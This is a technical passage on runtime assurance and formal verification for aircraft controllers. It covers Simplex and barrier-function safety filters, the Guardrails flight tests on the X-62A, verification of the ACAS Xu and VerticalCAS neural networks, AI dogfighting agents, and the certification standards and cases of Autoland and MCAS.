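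*SafeSpace* (2026) points out that checking a trajectory only at sampled times also enlarges the set slightly in the unsafe direction. In a 5-g pull-up over flat ground, with ten samples a second, the aircraft can dip only about two inches below its lowest sampled point. The effect matters more over a sharp ridge, because the aircraft travels 54 feet between samples.

The implicit set relies on one particular maneuver, so it is never larger than the largest recoverable set, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) compared the two sets in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* and found that, with a good backup maneuver, the implicit set is close to the largest set in many practical problems.

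### Combining two controllers that both make mistakes

The Simplex argument still needs a backup that somebody has verified. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking individual plans. A decision module always holds one stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found safe. Each cycle has four steps:

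1. The untrusted controller proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller proposes commands to follow it.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe throughout and ends in a state that stays safe, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The aircraft carries out the first command in the stored plan.

If the new plan passes, the aircraft does what the untrusted controller proposed. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the aircraft keeps following the previous plan. The safety proof is by induction. The first plan is safe, and the decision module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, so the aircraft is always following a safe plan. The proof holds even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the decision module is right.

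Mehmood and colleagues tested this on the F-16 model from the benchmark by Heidlauf and colleagues, with several aircraft in the same airspace. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle 70,000 to 90,000 feet across, flying at 807 feet per second. The untrusted controller sent each one straight toward the opposite side, so that all would meet in the middle. The backup maneuvers came from neural networks that compress the large advice table of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft.

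These networks were a poor fit for the task. They choose turns for one aircraft to avoid a single other aircraft, but the researchers ran them for every pair. Their advice also assumes that an aircraft starts turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. The decision module required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, three times the usual horizontal limit for a near collision.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
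|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks were safe without help but steered the aircraft much farther apart than necessary. Black-Box Simplex changed their paths less, which matters as much for a system that has to avoid nuisance activations as keeping the aircraft safe in the other two cases. With 15 aircraft, the combined model had 240 variables, and Mehmood and colleagues think the reachability tool Flow\* is unlikely to handle a model that large. The aircraft settled into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

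The half-foot margin in the largest case shows how much the result depends on a perfect model. The decision module predicted the flights with the same equations that generated them, without wind or sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues did include uncertainty in a separate test with seven simulated robots, and computing the reachable sets took two milliseconds or less. But those robots had linear dynamics, and the researchers consider such computation currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

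Speed would also be a problem for the large case. Simulating a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds at the reported rate, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe by following stored plans, but the system would seldom use the untrusted controller's commands.

The module accepts a plan as ending safely if the aircraft end up nearly level and have been moving apart for several seconds. This check relies on the fact that two aircraft flying straight at constant speed will never approach each other again once they are moving apart. However, the module allows up to 15 degrees of bank at the end, which at 807 feet per second is a turn of about 0.6 degrees per second. The reasoning therefore applies only if the aircraft also finish leveling their wings.

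### From a switch to a blend

A sudden switch suits a last-second recovery, but it is disruptive for a pilot or an automated controller that has to work close to a limit for minutes at a time. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual takeover. Such a function h is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, and the filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

If α is 0.5 per second and h is the height above a floor, the aircraft may descend at up to 500 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the floor, but at only 50 feet per second at 100 feet. The aircraft can therefore keep descending indefinitely without reaching the floor. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the pilot requested.

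However, there may be no permitted command. For example, an aircraft descending at 514 feet per second 100 feet above the floor cannot immediately slow to 50 feet per second. Backup control barrier functions avoid this problem by using the implicit safe set. The margin becomes the smallest clearance during the simulated backup maneuver, and that maneuver always provides an acceptable command. The filter must also calculate how the clearance depends on the current state, which for a 16-variable model means computing 256 additional quantities throughout the simulation.

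Guardrails, a system that a team tested on a modified F-16, avoids the extra calculation by mixing two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the rule as

command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup's command), with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

Here h is the margin of the implicit safe set, and β sets how close to the edge the backup takes over. Suppose β is 0.005 per foot, the pilot requests 0.5 g, and the backup requests 1.2 g. At a margin of 1,000 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the aircraft gets almost 0.5 g, as the pilot requested. At 100 feet, λ is 0.61 and the aircraft gets 0.92 g. At the edge, λ is 1 and the aircraft gets the backup's 1.2 g.

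The theorem behind the rule is that the aircraft never leaves the implicit safe set, whatever the pilot commands. At the edge of the set, only the backup is acting, and it keeps the aircraft inside. Because the blend varies continuously, the aircraft cannot leave the set before the backup has full control.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software and that an AI agent can also fly. In five flights between September 9 and 20, 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits that Guardrails enforced. Singletary and his co-authors report success on all 14 test points and believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary co-founded and heads a company that develops software like Guardrails.

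Guardrails predicted the motion with an eight-variable point-mass model: roll, pitch and yaw angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate, and load factor (the g that the pilot feels). The model omits wind, holds airspeed constant, and sets the angle of attack to zero. Roll rate and load factor approach their commanded values smoothly, with a short lag.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn to whichever side was shorter. A level turn at bank angle φ has a load factor of 1/cos φ, so 60 degrees of bank requires 2 g. At the benchmark's 540 feet per second, that turn would have a radius of about 5,200 feet and last 30 seconds.

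The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed inside the band, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. While the pilot pushed against a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as the blend shifted back and forth. A stronger takeover would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less authority.

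Other tests used a geofence, a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross. In one, the pilot commanded hard rolls toward the fence for about 25 seconds while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it. The last tests combined the fence, the floor and a load limit, and one lasted ten minutes.

In the model, the load factor cannot overshoot its command, so capping the command at 4 g is enough to prove that the pilot never feels more than 4 g. In flight, the measured load factor exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the simple lag assumed in the model.

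| | What the theorem covers | What the flights showed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | the eight-variable model, without wind | the real X-62A in real air |
| Pilot's commands | all of them, for unlimited time | the attempts that pilots made at 14 test points |
| Altitude and fence | no violation | no violation |
| Load factor | no violation | brief overshoots of a fraction of a g |

Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence. Even if the tests had been random draws, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The tests are useful because they show that a guarantee about a very simple model can hold for a real fighter when the margins are wide.

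A ground collision recovery would be a harder test of the method. The backup assumes that the aircraft is upright, and in the combined test of fence and floor the pilot approached the floor with the nose only about five degrees down. A level turn would not recover an aircraft from a 72-degree dive. The model's assumption of zero angle of attack would also matter more. In level flight at 540 feet per second with an angle of attack of 5 degrees, the model's altitude equation gives a climb of 47 feet per second. Frequent altitude measurements can correct this error during a slow approach to a floor, but a late pull-up leaves little time for correction.

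The turn is also a permanent escape only because the modeled fence is a single straight line. Inside a closed area, an aircraft that flies away from one side eventually reaches the opposite side. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the model does not track.

### When the backup is the wrong maneuver

A backup maneuver that avoids the ground may still cause a collision, since a pull-up can hit an aircraft overhead and a 180-degree turn is dangerous in formation. Separate monitors for the ground and for traffic do not solve this, because an aircraft can be inside both safe sets and have no single maneuver that avoids both hazards. For example, one monitor may find that a pull-up would still clear the ground while the other finds that a descent would still clear the traffic. Both allow the flight to continue, and a moment later they call for conflicting maneuvers.

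An integrated system can avoid this by choosing a maneuver that clears both hazards. Hobbs and colleagues describe one such system, Auto ICAS, which rules out any maneuver for avoiding traffic that would fly the aircraft into the ground. They note that this integration greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors can instead respond to the most urgent threat first, as a human pilot would, which can mean crossing a geofence to avoid a hill. Guardrails enforced its geofence and altitude floor with a single backup maneuver that respected both, but Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work.

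The need to avoid nuisance interventions limits how much margin any of these systems can have. One pilot in the development program thought that a single false recovery would lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery is acceptable if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. In the benchmark's dive, that is about 770 feet of descent, which has to cover every source of error. A wing that delivers 4 g instead of 5 uses about 430 feet, a g build-up 0.3 seconds late uses 150, and a downdraft of 30 feet per second uses another 150, for a total of about 730 feet.

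Some interventions are unnecessary even with a perfect model. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute them to the way these filters judge a state by whether the backup would work from it, not by whether the current course is safe. A pilot who is turning along a valley may be in no danger, but if a straight pull-up would only just clear the slope ahead, the system takes control. The gatekeeper method reduces the problem by simulating the main controller's own plan and looking for the latest safe moment to switch to the backup. This works when the main controller is software, but a monitor cannot simulate what a pilot is about to do.

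Shared sensors undermine the separation between the untrusted controller and its backup. Every theorem in this section assumes the measured state is correct. If the navigation system reports that an inverted aircraft is upright, the recovery pulls it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs for missing or implausible data and does not activate if it finds a fault, which leaves the pilot without protection. A pilot who can see the horizon may still notice the error, but an automated controller that uses the same navigation data would fail together with its backup.

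The terrain map also acts as a sensor, because the monitor uses it in place of a measurement of the ground ahead. On a 45-degree slope, every foot of horizontal position error changes the expected ground height by a foot. The monitor cannot avoid a new tower that is missing from the database, however accurate its model of the aircraft. A wider buffer covers some of these errors, but it uses up part of the same 1.5 seconds.

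## Neural networks in the control loop

Run-time assurance can keep an aircraft safe even if nobody has verified its main controller. But each takeover by the backup interrupts the flight, so engineers want to know beforehand where the main controller goes wrong. This is hard to find out for a learned controller, which is usually a trained neural network.

An engineer can explain each number in the F-16 benchmark's elevator rule. The weight on the pitch rate, for example, damps pitching. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step, max(0, x), is called a ReLU. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and none has a purpose that an engineer could check separately.

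Part of the specification is also implicit in the training. Designers choose examples for the network to imitate, or a score for it to maximize, and the training program adjusts the weights until the results are good on average. In situations that were rare in training, the output depends on how the weights happened to fit the common ones. Verifiers therefore have to write a specification afterwards and can easily miss a requirement that the designers only implied through their examples.

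A small change in the input can also switch the output. Many learned controllers score each available maneuver, and the software picks the one with the best score. Where two scores are almost equal, a difference of a few feet in measured position can change the choice from a left turn to a right turn. A hand-written guard also switches abruptly, but its designers chose where it switches. A network's switching boundary results from training, and its exact shape is unknown until someone analyzes it.

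### From a table to 45 networks

Much of the research on verifying learned controllers has used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Like the airliner version, it started as a table of scores. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that a computer fills in such a table by treating an encounter as a random process and computing the advice with the best expected score at every point on a grid.

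Researchers proposed replacing the ACAS Xu table with 45 neural networks, which together are about one-thousandth its size. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The advisories are no advice, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

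Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,300 weights and constants. The 45 networks together hold roughly 600,000 numbers, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, so the table must have taken up more than two gigabytes. The compression loses some accuracy and changes the verification problem. Researchers checked the airliner table point by point, but a network gives an answer for every input in a continuous range.

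### Checking the networks by themselves

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a method for proving properties of ReLU networks and tested it on the networks in the ACAS Xu prototype, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. One property requires the network to advise a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft. The tool searches all inputs that fit this description for one where "no advice" gets the best score, and the property holds if it can show that none exists.

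Once the set of neurons with a positive sum is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can settle the question. However, 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, combinations. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard linear programming method unrelated to the Simplex architecture. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it proceeds. It may have to split the problem into "on" and "off" cases for some neurons, but it can often avoid this.

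*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The competition uses the same ten properties, four on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each tool gets 116 seconds per problem, and the strongest tools solve nearly all of them within that limit.

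The fastest tools run on graphics processors and combine bounds with splitting. If a neuron's sum x lies between −1 and 3, the tool replaces the bent line max(0, x) with a triangle that contains it, whose upper edge is the line 0.75·(x + 1). This keeps the calculation linear but adds an error of up to 0.75. If the sum lies between 1 and 3, the neuron passes it on unchanged and there is no error. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, the tool splits the input range or separates a neuron's "on" and "off" cases, then tries again on each part.

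A sound method can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug. In the main part of the competition, judges marked five results from the tool NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, out of roughly 2,400 solved problems, and two from CORA, out of roughly 1,900. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that, because of rounding, broke a property on one computer and satisfied it on another.

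### Every advisory a turn, and still a collision

A proof about a network covers only one evaluation of it, not how the aircraft then moves or what the network outputs a second later from the new position. Whether the network succeeds over time can also depend on how often it updates its command. In a small example from the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network has half a second to bring an inverted pendulum's angle below 1 radian and must then keep it there. Three tools proved that the network succeeds if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax modeled the updates as continuous instead and found a starting state from which the same network fails.

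Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the ACAS Xu networks and the aircraft together. In one encounter they found, the protected aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and an intruder approaches from the front left at 1,113 feet per second. The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within the system's 60,760-foot range, and every later advisory is also a right turn. After 56 seconds the aircraft are 309 feet apart, closer than the 500-foot limit for a near collision.

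These outputs would satisfy a specification that only required the networks to choose a turn whenever an intruder is on a collision course, but the turn was in the wrong direction. Under the same assumptions, a strong left turn through 90 degrees, followed by straight flight, would have kept the aircraft about 5,500 feet apart.

In another encounter, the intruder approaches a slower aircraft from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The slower aircraft is already moving out of its way, and without any advice the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart. When they are still 54,500 feet apart, the system starts to advise right turns, and it continues until the slower aircraft is back in the intruder's path, 254 feet away. Bak and Tran point out that engineers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of simulated collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still cause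 collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

In a third encounter, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision, just as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft. The network receives the bearing as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, and both ends of that range mean "directly behind", so a slight movement across that line sends the input from one end of the range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

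### Working backward from the collision

To find such encounters, Bak and Tran worked backward from the collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.3 million small sets of positions, speeds and headings. For each set, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions where the networks would have given the advice that leads there. They repeated this step until no positions were left or the intruder was still outside the system's range. If the intruder was outside the range, a collision can develop from a normal start.

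Bak and Tran avoided reasoning about the network's layers by rounding the state before it enters the network, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network then receives only a finite number of inputs, so a program can run it on each one, however large the network is. Rounding changes the controller, so they checked the collisions they found by replaying them with the original networks. They usually found and confirmed a collision in less than a minute.

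The assumptions favor the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the aircraft turns immediately at exactly the advised rate. Sensor noise and slow reactions therefore cannot explain the failures. However, the failures are rare in random encounters, with an average of about 17 near collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, or one in 88,000. In these near collisions, the protected aircraft was typically very slow, at 133 feet per second (79 knots), and the intruder fast, at 998 feet per second.

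In 150 million random simulations, no aircraft faster than 452 feet per second had a near collision, but the backward search found a near collision at 964 feet per second. The search also proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This proof required checking 3.7 million sets, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Few unmanned aircraft fly at those speeds, which are close to or above the speed of sound.

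That proof does not apply to the original networks. An aircraft could carry the rounded version instead, but its advice would be slightly coarser. Rounding would in effect turn the networks back into a lookup table, with few enough cells for a program to check them all.

### What the pilot is assumed to do

On an airliner, the collision avoidance system advises a pilot, whose response is part of the closed loop. VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks modeled on ACAS X, shows how much the outcome depends on that response. In the July 2026 competition, an intruder flies 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

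When the advice is to climb, the benchmark lets the pilot accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. Most tools cannot efficiently analyze every choice, so in the competition the pilot always picks either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With the middle value, CORA proved the two slower descents safe and found violations in the two faster ones. With the worst-case value, it proved only the slowest descent safe. CROWN-Reach gave the same result in all eight cases.

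A hand calculation reproduces these verdicts. A descending aircraft loses v²/(2a) of altitude before it levels off, where v is its descent speed and a is its upward acceleration. From the closest starting altitude, it can lose at most 29 feet.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Feet lost at g/4 (worst) | Feet lost at 7g/24 (middle) | Feet lost at g/3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 23.6 | 20.2 | 17.7 |
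| 22.5 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| 25.5 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 30.3 |
| 28.5 | 50.5 | 43.2 | 37.8 |

The cases CORA proved are those in the worst and middle columns that stay below 29 feet. This match implies that the networks advise a climb in the first second. In the two fastest descents, even the hardest pull loses more than 29 feet, so no controller could prevent a violation from the closest starting altitude. Those violations come from the starting states and the limits on the pilot.

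The pilot in this model also reacts instantly. With a one-second delay, even the slowest descent would use 19.5 of the 29 feet before the pull began. The pull needs another 20 feet, so all four cases would fail. The ACAS X proofs allowed for a five-second delay. A violation in this test is less serious than it sounds, though, because the ten seconds end 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, leaving time to climb away.

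Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) let the response vary in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*. Three choices each second for ten seconds allow up to 59,049 sequences. Their method follows all of them together by representing many separate sets with one formula that contains yes-or-no variables. They first showed that only four of the nine advisories can occur in this part of the state space, so they could leave out five networks. The analysis then took 0.8 seconds to find a violation.

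Following every sequence also covers cases that the "worst response" results may miss. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder in one second may also change the advice that follows, so a proof for that response does not necessarily cover the others.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

How engineers train a controller can make it much faster to verify. In a navigation test in the 2026 competition, a simulated robot has six seconds to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The organizers trained two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using single states. For the second, they surrounded each state with a set of nearby states and adjusted the weights using the whole set.

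| Tool | Set-trained controller | Ordinary controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 2.3 seconds | proved in 412 seconds, with repeated splitting |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 22 seconds, with 25 boxes | proved in 135 seconds, with 640 boxes |
| JuliaReach | proved in 7.6 seconds | not proved |

Training on sets favors networks whose output changes little when the input changes a little. This keeps the computed sets small and reduces the number of neurons whose sums could be either positive or negative, which are the neurons where the bounds lose accuracy. The comparison measured only how easy the controllers were to verify. A controller trained this way may be more cautious or slower.

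A program called ReluSplitter shows the same effect in reverse. It rewrites networks, including those of ACAS Xu, so that more of their neurons can switch. Each new network computes the same function as the original but is harder for tools to verify. Proofs about two controllers that fly identically can therefore take very different amounts of work.

A robustly trained controller is not necessarily safe. For the competition's double pendulum, tools proved the "less robust" controller safe but found that the "more robust" one violates its stricter specification.

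The networks in these closed-loop tests have at most about a thousand neurons. Kaulen and colleagues' competition, which tests networks by themselves, includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Network size is only part of the difficulty, because over-approximation also builds up with every control step, as in the cart-and-pole problem.

### Network checks that add up to a proof

One way to prevent this build-up is to prove a property of the network alone that guarantees the closed loop is safe. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed such a method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). They first prove in dL, the logic for hybrid systems, that any controller obeying a certain rule keeps the system inside an invariant set. A network verifier then checks that the network obeys the rule in every state of that set.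 If both steps succeed, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

In the point-mass pull-up, for example, the invariant F is the altitude left over after subtracting the height that the pull-up needs, and F never falls while the aircraft generates at least five times its weight in lift. Suppose a network sets the lift every tenth of a second, the lift is never negative, and the speed never exceeds 540 feet per second. F can then fall by at most about 56 feet between two decisions. To keep F from falling below zero, it is therefore enough for the network to command lift of at least five times the weight whenever F is below 60 feet. A verifier checks this by searching for an input with F between 0 and 60 feet for which the network commands less.

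This is a property of the network alone, like the requirement to turn when an intruder is ahead, but here a theorem guarantees that it is enough. The condition on F is curved, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer soundly divide curved conditions into many linear ones. They applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, proving safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapping the regions where the advice is unsafe in others.

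Other researchers train a second network to describe the invariant set. For cersyve, a problem set in Kaulen and colleagues' competition, Yujie Yang and colleagues merged such a network with the controller and the equations of motion into one larger network. A verifier then has to prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that the system never leaves the set. The nine tasks have two to six variables, far fewer than the F-16 model.

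The developers of α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier, proposed a similar problem about the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. To make the problem easier for network verifiers, they replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small network that approximates them. A proof would therefore need a bound on the approximation error to apply to the original equations.

### AI agents on the X-62A

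In September 2023, AI agents acting as learned controllers flew a full-size fighter, the X-62A, in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, according to an April 2024 announcement by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency. The aircraft practiced defensive maneuvers first, then attacked, and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while an AI agent flew it.

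Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The X-62A can also disconnect experimental software automatically and return to its normal flight controls when the flight exceeds set limits. The program required the agents to follow the same training rules as human pilots, including a minimum distance from the other aircraft.

The safety pilot is a weaker safeguard at close range. If the aircraft approached each other at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. A pilot would have had almost no time to notice a wrong turn and correct it. Protection at that distance has to come from an automatic system or from the agent's own behavior.

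Nobody has published a proof that the agents themselves are safe. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, so a proof about one version would soon have been out of date. The problem is also much larger than those in the competitions, because two aircraft with the benchmark's 16 variables each give 32 variables, and the opponent may maneuver freely.

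A verified filter such as Guardrails, which later flew on the same aircraft, would not need a new proof after each change to the agent. But Guardrails does not yet keep the aircraft away from others, the protection an agent in a dogfight would need most.

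## Certifying automated and learned flight controllers

The AI agents on the X-62A flew in a test program, with safety pilots who could switch them off. To put such a controller into everyday service, a manufacturer has to convince an airworthiness authority that the aircraft is safe with it on board. For civil aircraft, that is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Both consider how bad each possible failure would be and require more evidence for the worse ones, but neither requires proof that the aircraft can never crash.

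### Hazard classes and the 10⁻⁹ target

The manufacturer first lists the ways each function could fail. For an automatic recovery, these include not starting, starting when nothing is wrong, and rolling the wrong way. The manufacturer then classifies each failure by its effect. For large airplanes, the class sets a limit on the failure's probability and an assurance level, from A to E, for the software involved.

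| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | every condition shown to matter |
| Hazardous | large loss of safety margin, a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | every decision, both ways |
| Major | heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | every statement |
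| Minor | slight loss of margin | 10⁻³ | D | none |
| No safety effect | none | none | E | none |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. Also, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

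Engineers can estimate failure rates for pumps and sensors, but not for software, which fails only when it meets an input that its designers handled wrongly. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test software long enough to measure a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators therefore accept evidence about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software. Level A software has met the most demanding set of checks, but the level does not imply any particular failure rate.

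### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C is the standard that both the FAA and EASA accept for airborne software. It has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Most of them support one chain of reasoning linking what the aircraft should do to the code.

In the F-16 benchmark, the chain for pitch control might start with a system requirement that the aircraft reach 5 g without overshooting by more than a stated amount. Engineers derive a software requirement from it, for example that the elevator command include 31.0 times the pitch rate, and a programmer writes a line of code that does this. The manufacturer maintains traceability by keeping records that link the requirement, the line and the tests in both directions, so a reviewer can find out why any line exists.

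Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the software starts a recovery if the predicted path reaches the buffer and the system is switched on. One test in which both conditions hold runs every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the recovery does not start. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, so code that no test reaches may do something the requirements don't call for. Coverage is mainly a way to find such unintended behavior.

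DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets a proof replace part of the testing. A manufacturer can prove that the code meets a requirement for every input instead of running selected cases, as Airbus did for some of the A380's software. The manufacturer has to justify that the proof method is sound. Because a proof does not run the code, the manufacturer also has to replace the coverage measurement with other evidence, including evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows. Some tests on the actual flight computer are still necessary.

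A proof under DO-333 concerns the software. It could show that a flight computer calculates the pull-up invariant F correctly, but not that the aircraft stays above the ground while F is positive. The manufacturer supports that claim at the system level with analysis, simulation and flight tests. A flowpipe or a dL proof could be part of that analysis, but no rule specifies which tests it would replace.

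### How military approval differs

The U.S. Air Force certifies its own aircraft, so the F-16's Auto GCAS did not have to meet the civil rules. The military system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by severity and by probability over the life of an item. A hazard that could kill someone is a "serious" risk if its lifetime probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A senior official can accept such a risk in writing after consulting the people who will operate the aircraft. For a fighter designed to fly 8,000 hours, a lifetime probability of one in a thousand is 1.25×10⁻⁷ per hour, about 125 times the civil limit for a catastrophic failure.

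For software, the standard uses the software's degree of control instead of an estimated probability. Software that acts on its own in a potentially fatal situation needs the most thorough analysis, down to the code.

This process suits a system like Auto GCAS because the same organization bears the losses with or without the system, so the organization can weigh the pilots saved against the risk added. Civil certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given little credit for the accidents the system prevents.

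### Garmin Autoland

A fully automated system can be certified for civil aircraft. Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly it. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself when it detects that the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft (Walsh 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). It then chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, talks to air traffic control and lands.

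The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, four years before it published its plan for AI. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft across more than 15 models had Autoland, including nearly 250 retrofits. The models certified in 2026 included the first twin-engine jets with Autoland.

Emergency automatic landing is easier to certify than a last-second recovery. Airliners already used automatic landing, and engineers can write a requirement for each step. The maneuver usually starts with plenty of altitude and time. A failure to land adds little risk if nobody on board could have landed the aircraft. The more serious hazard is an unwanted activation with a healthy crew, but a pilot can cancel the maneuver.

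Autoland's first emergency use came in late December 2025, near Denver. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, a Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure, and controllers could not reach the crew. The system took over and landed the aircraft. The operator said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks at once and were ready to take back control. The landing showed that the system works in a real flight, but not that it can save an aircraft whose pilots are unconscious. With 95 percent confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. Confidence in Autoland still comes almost entirely from its design, analysis and testing.

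### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was also conventional software. The MAX's engines were larger and farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily at high angles of attack. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. It read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. False readings activated it repeatedly soon after takeoff on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

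MCAS did what its requirements specified, but Boeing misclassified the hazard. It rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract the problem. The guidance of the time assumed that they would respond within about four seconds.

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. If the pilot did not intervene, it moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had found the result catastrophic. MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot corrected the trim. In the accidents, the pilots also had to deal with false stall and airspeed warnings, but Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault that produced them.

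Much of the rest of the safety case depended on that classification. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have prevented the design from relying on one sensor. Verification would probably not have caught the mistake, because a reachability analysis that assumed pilots would respond within four seconds could well have found the design safe. The revised version, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates once per event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

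### Where a neural network breaks the argument

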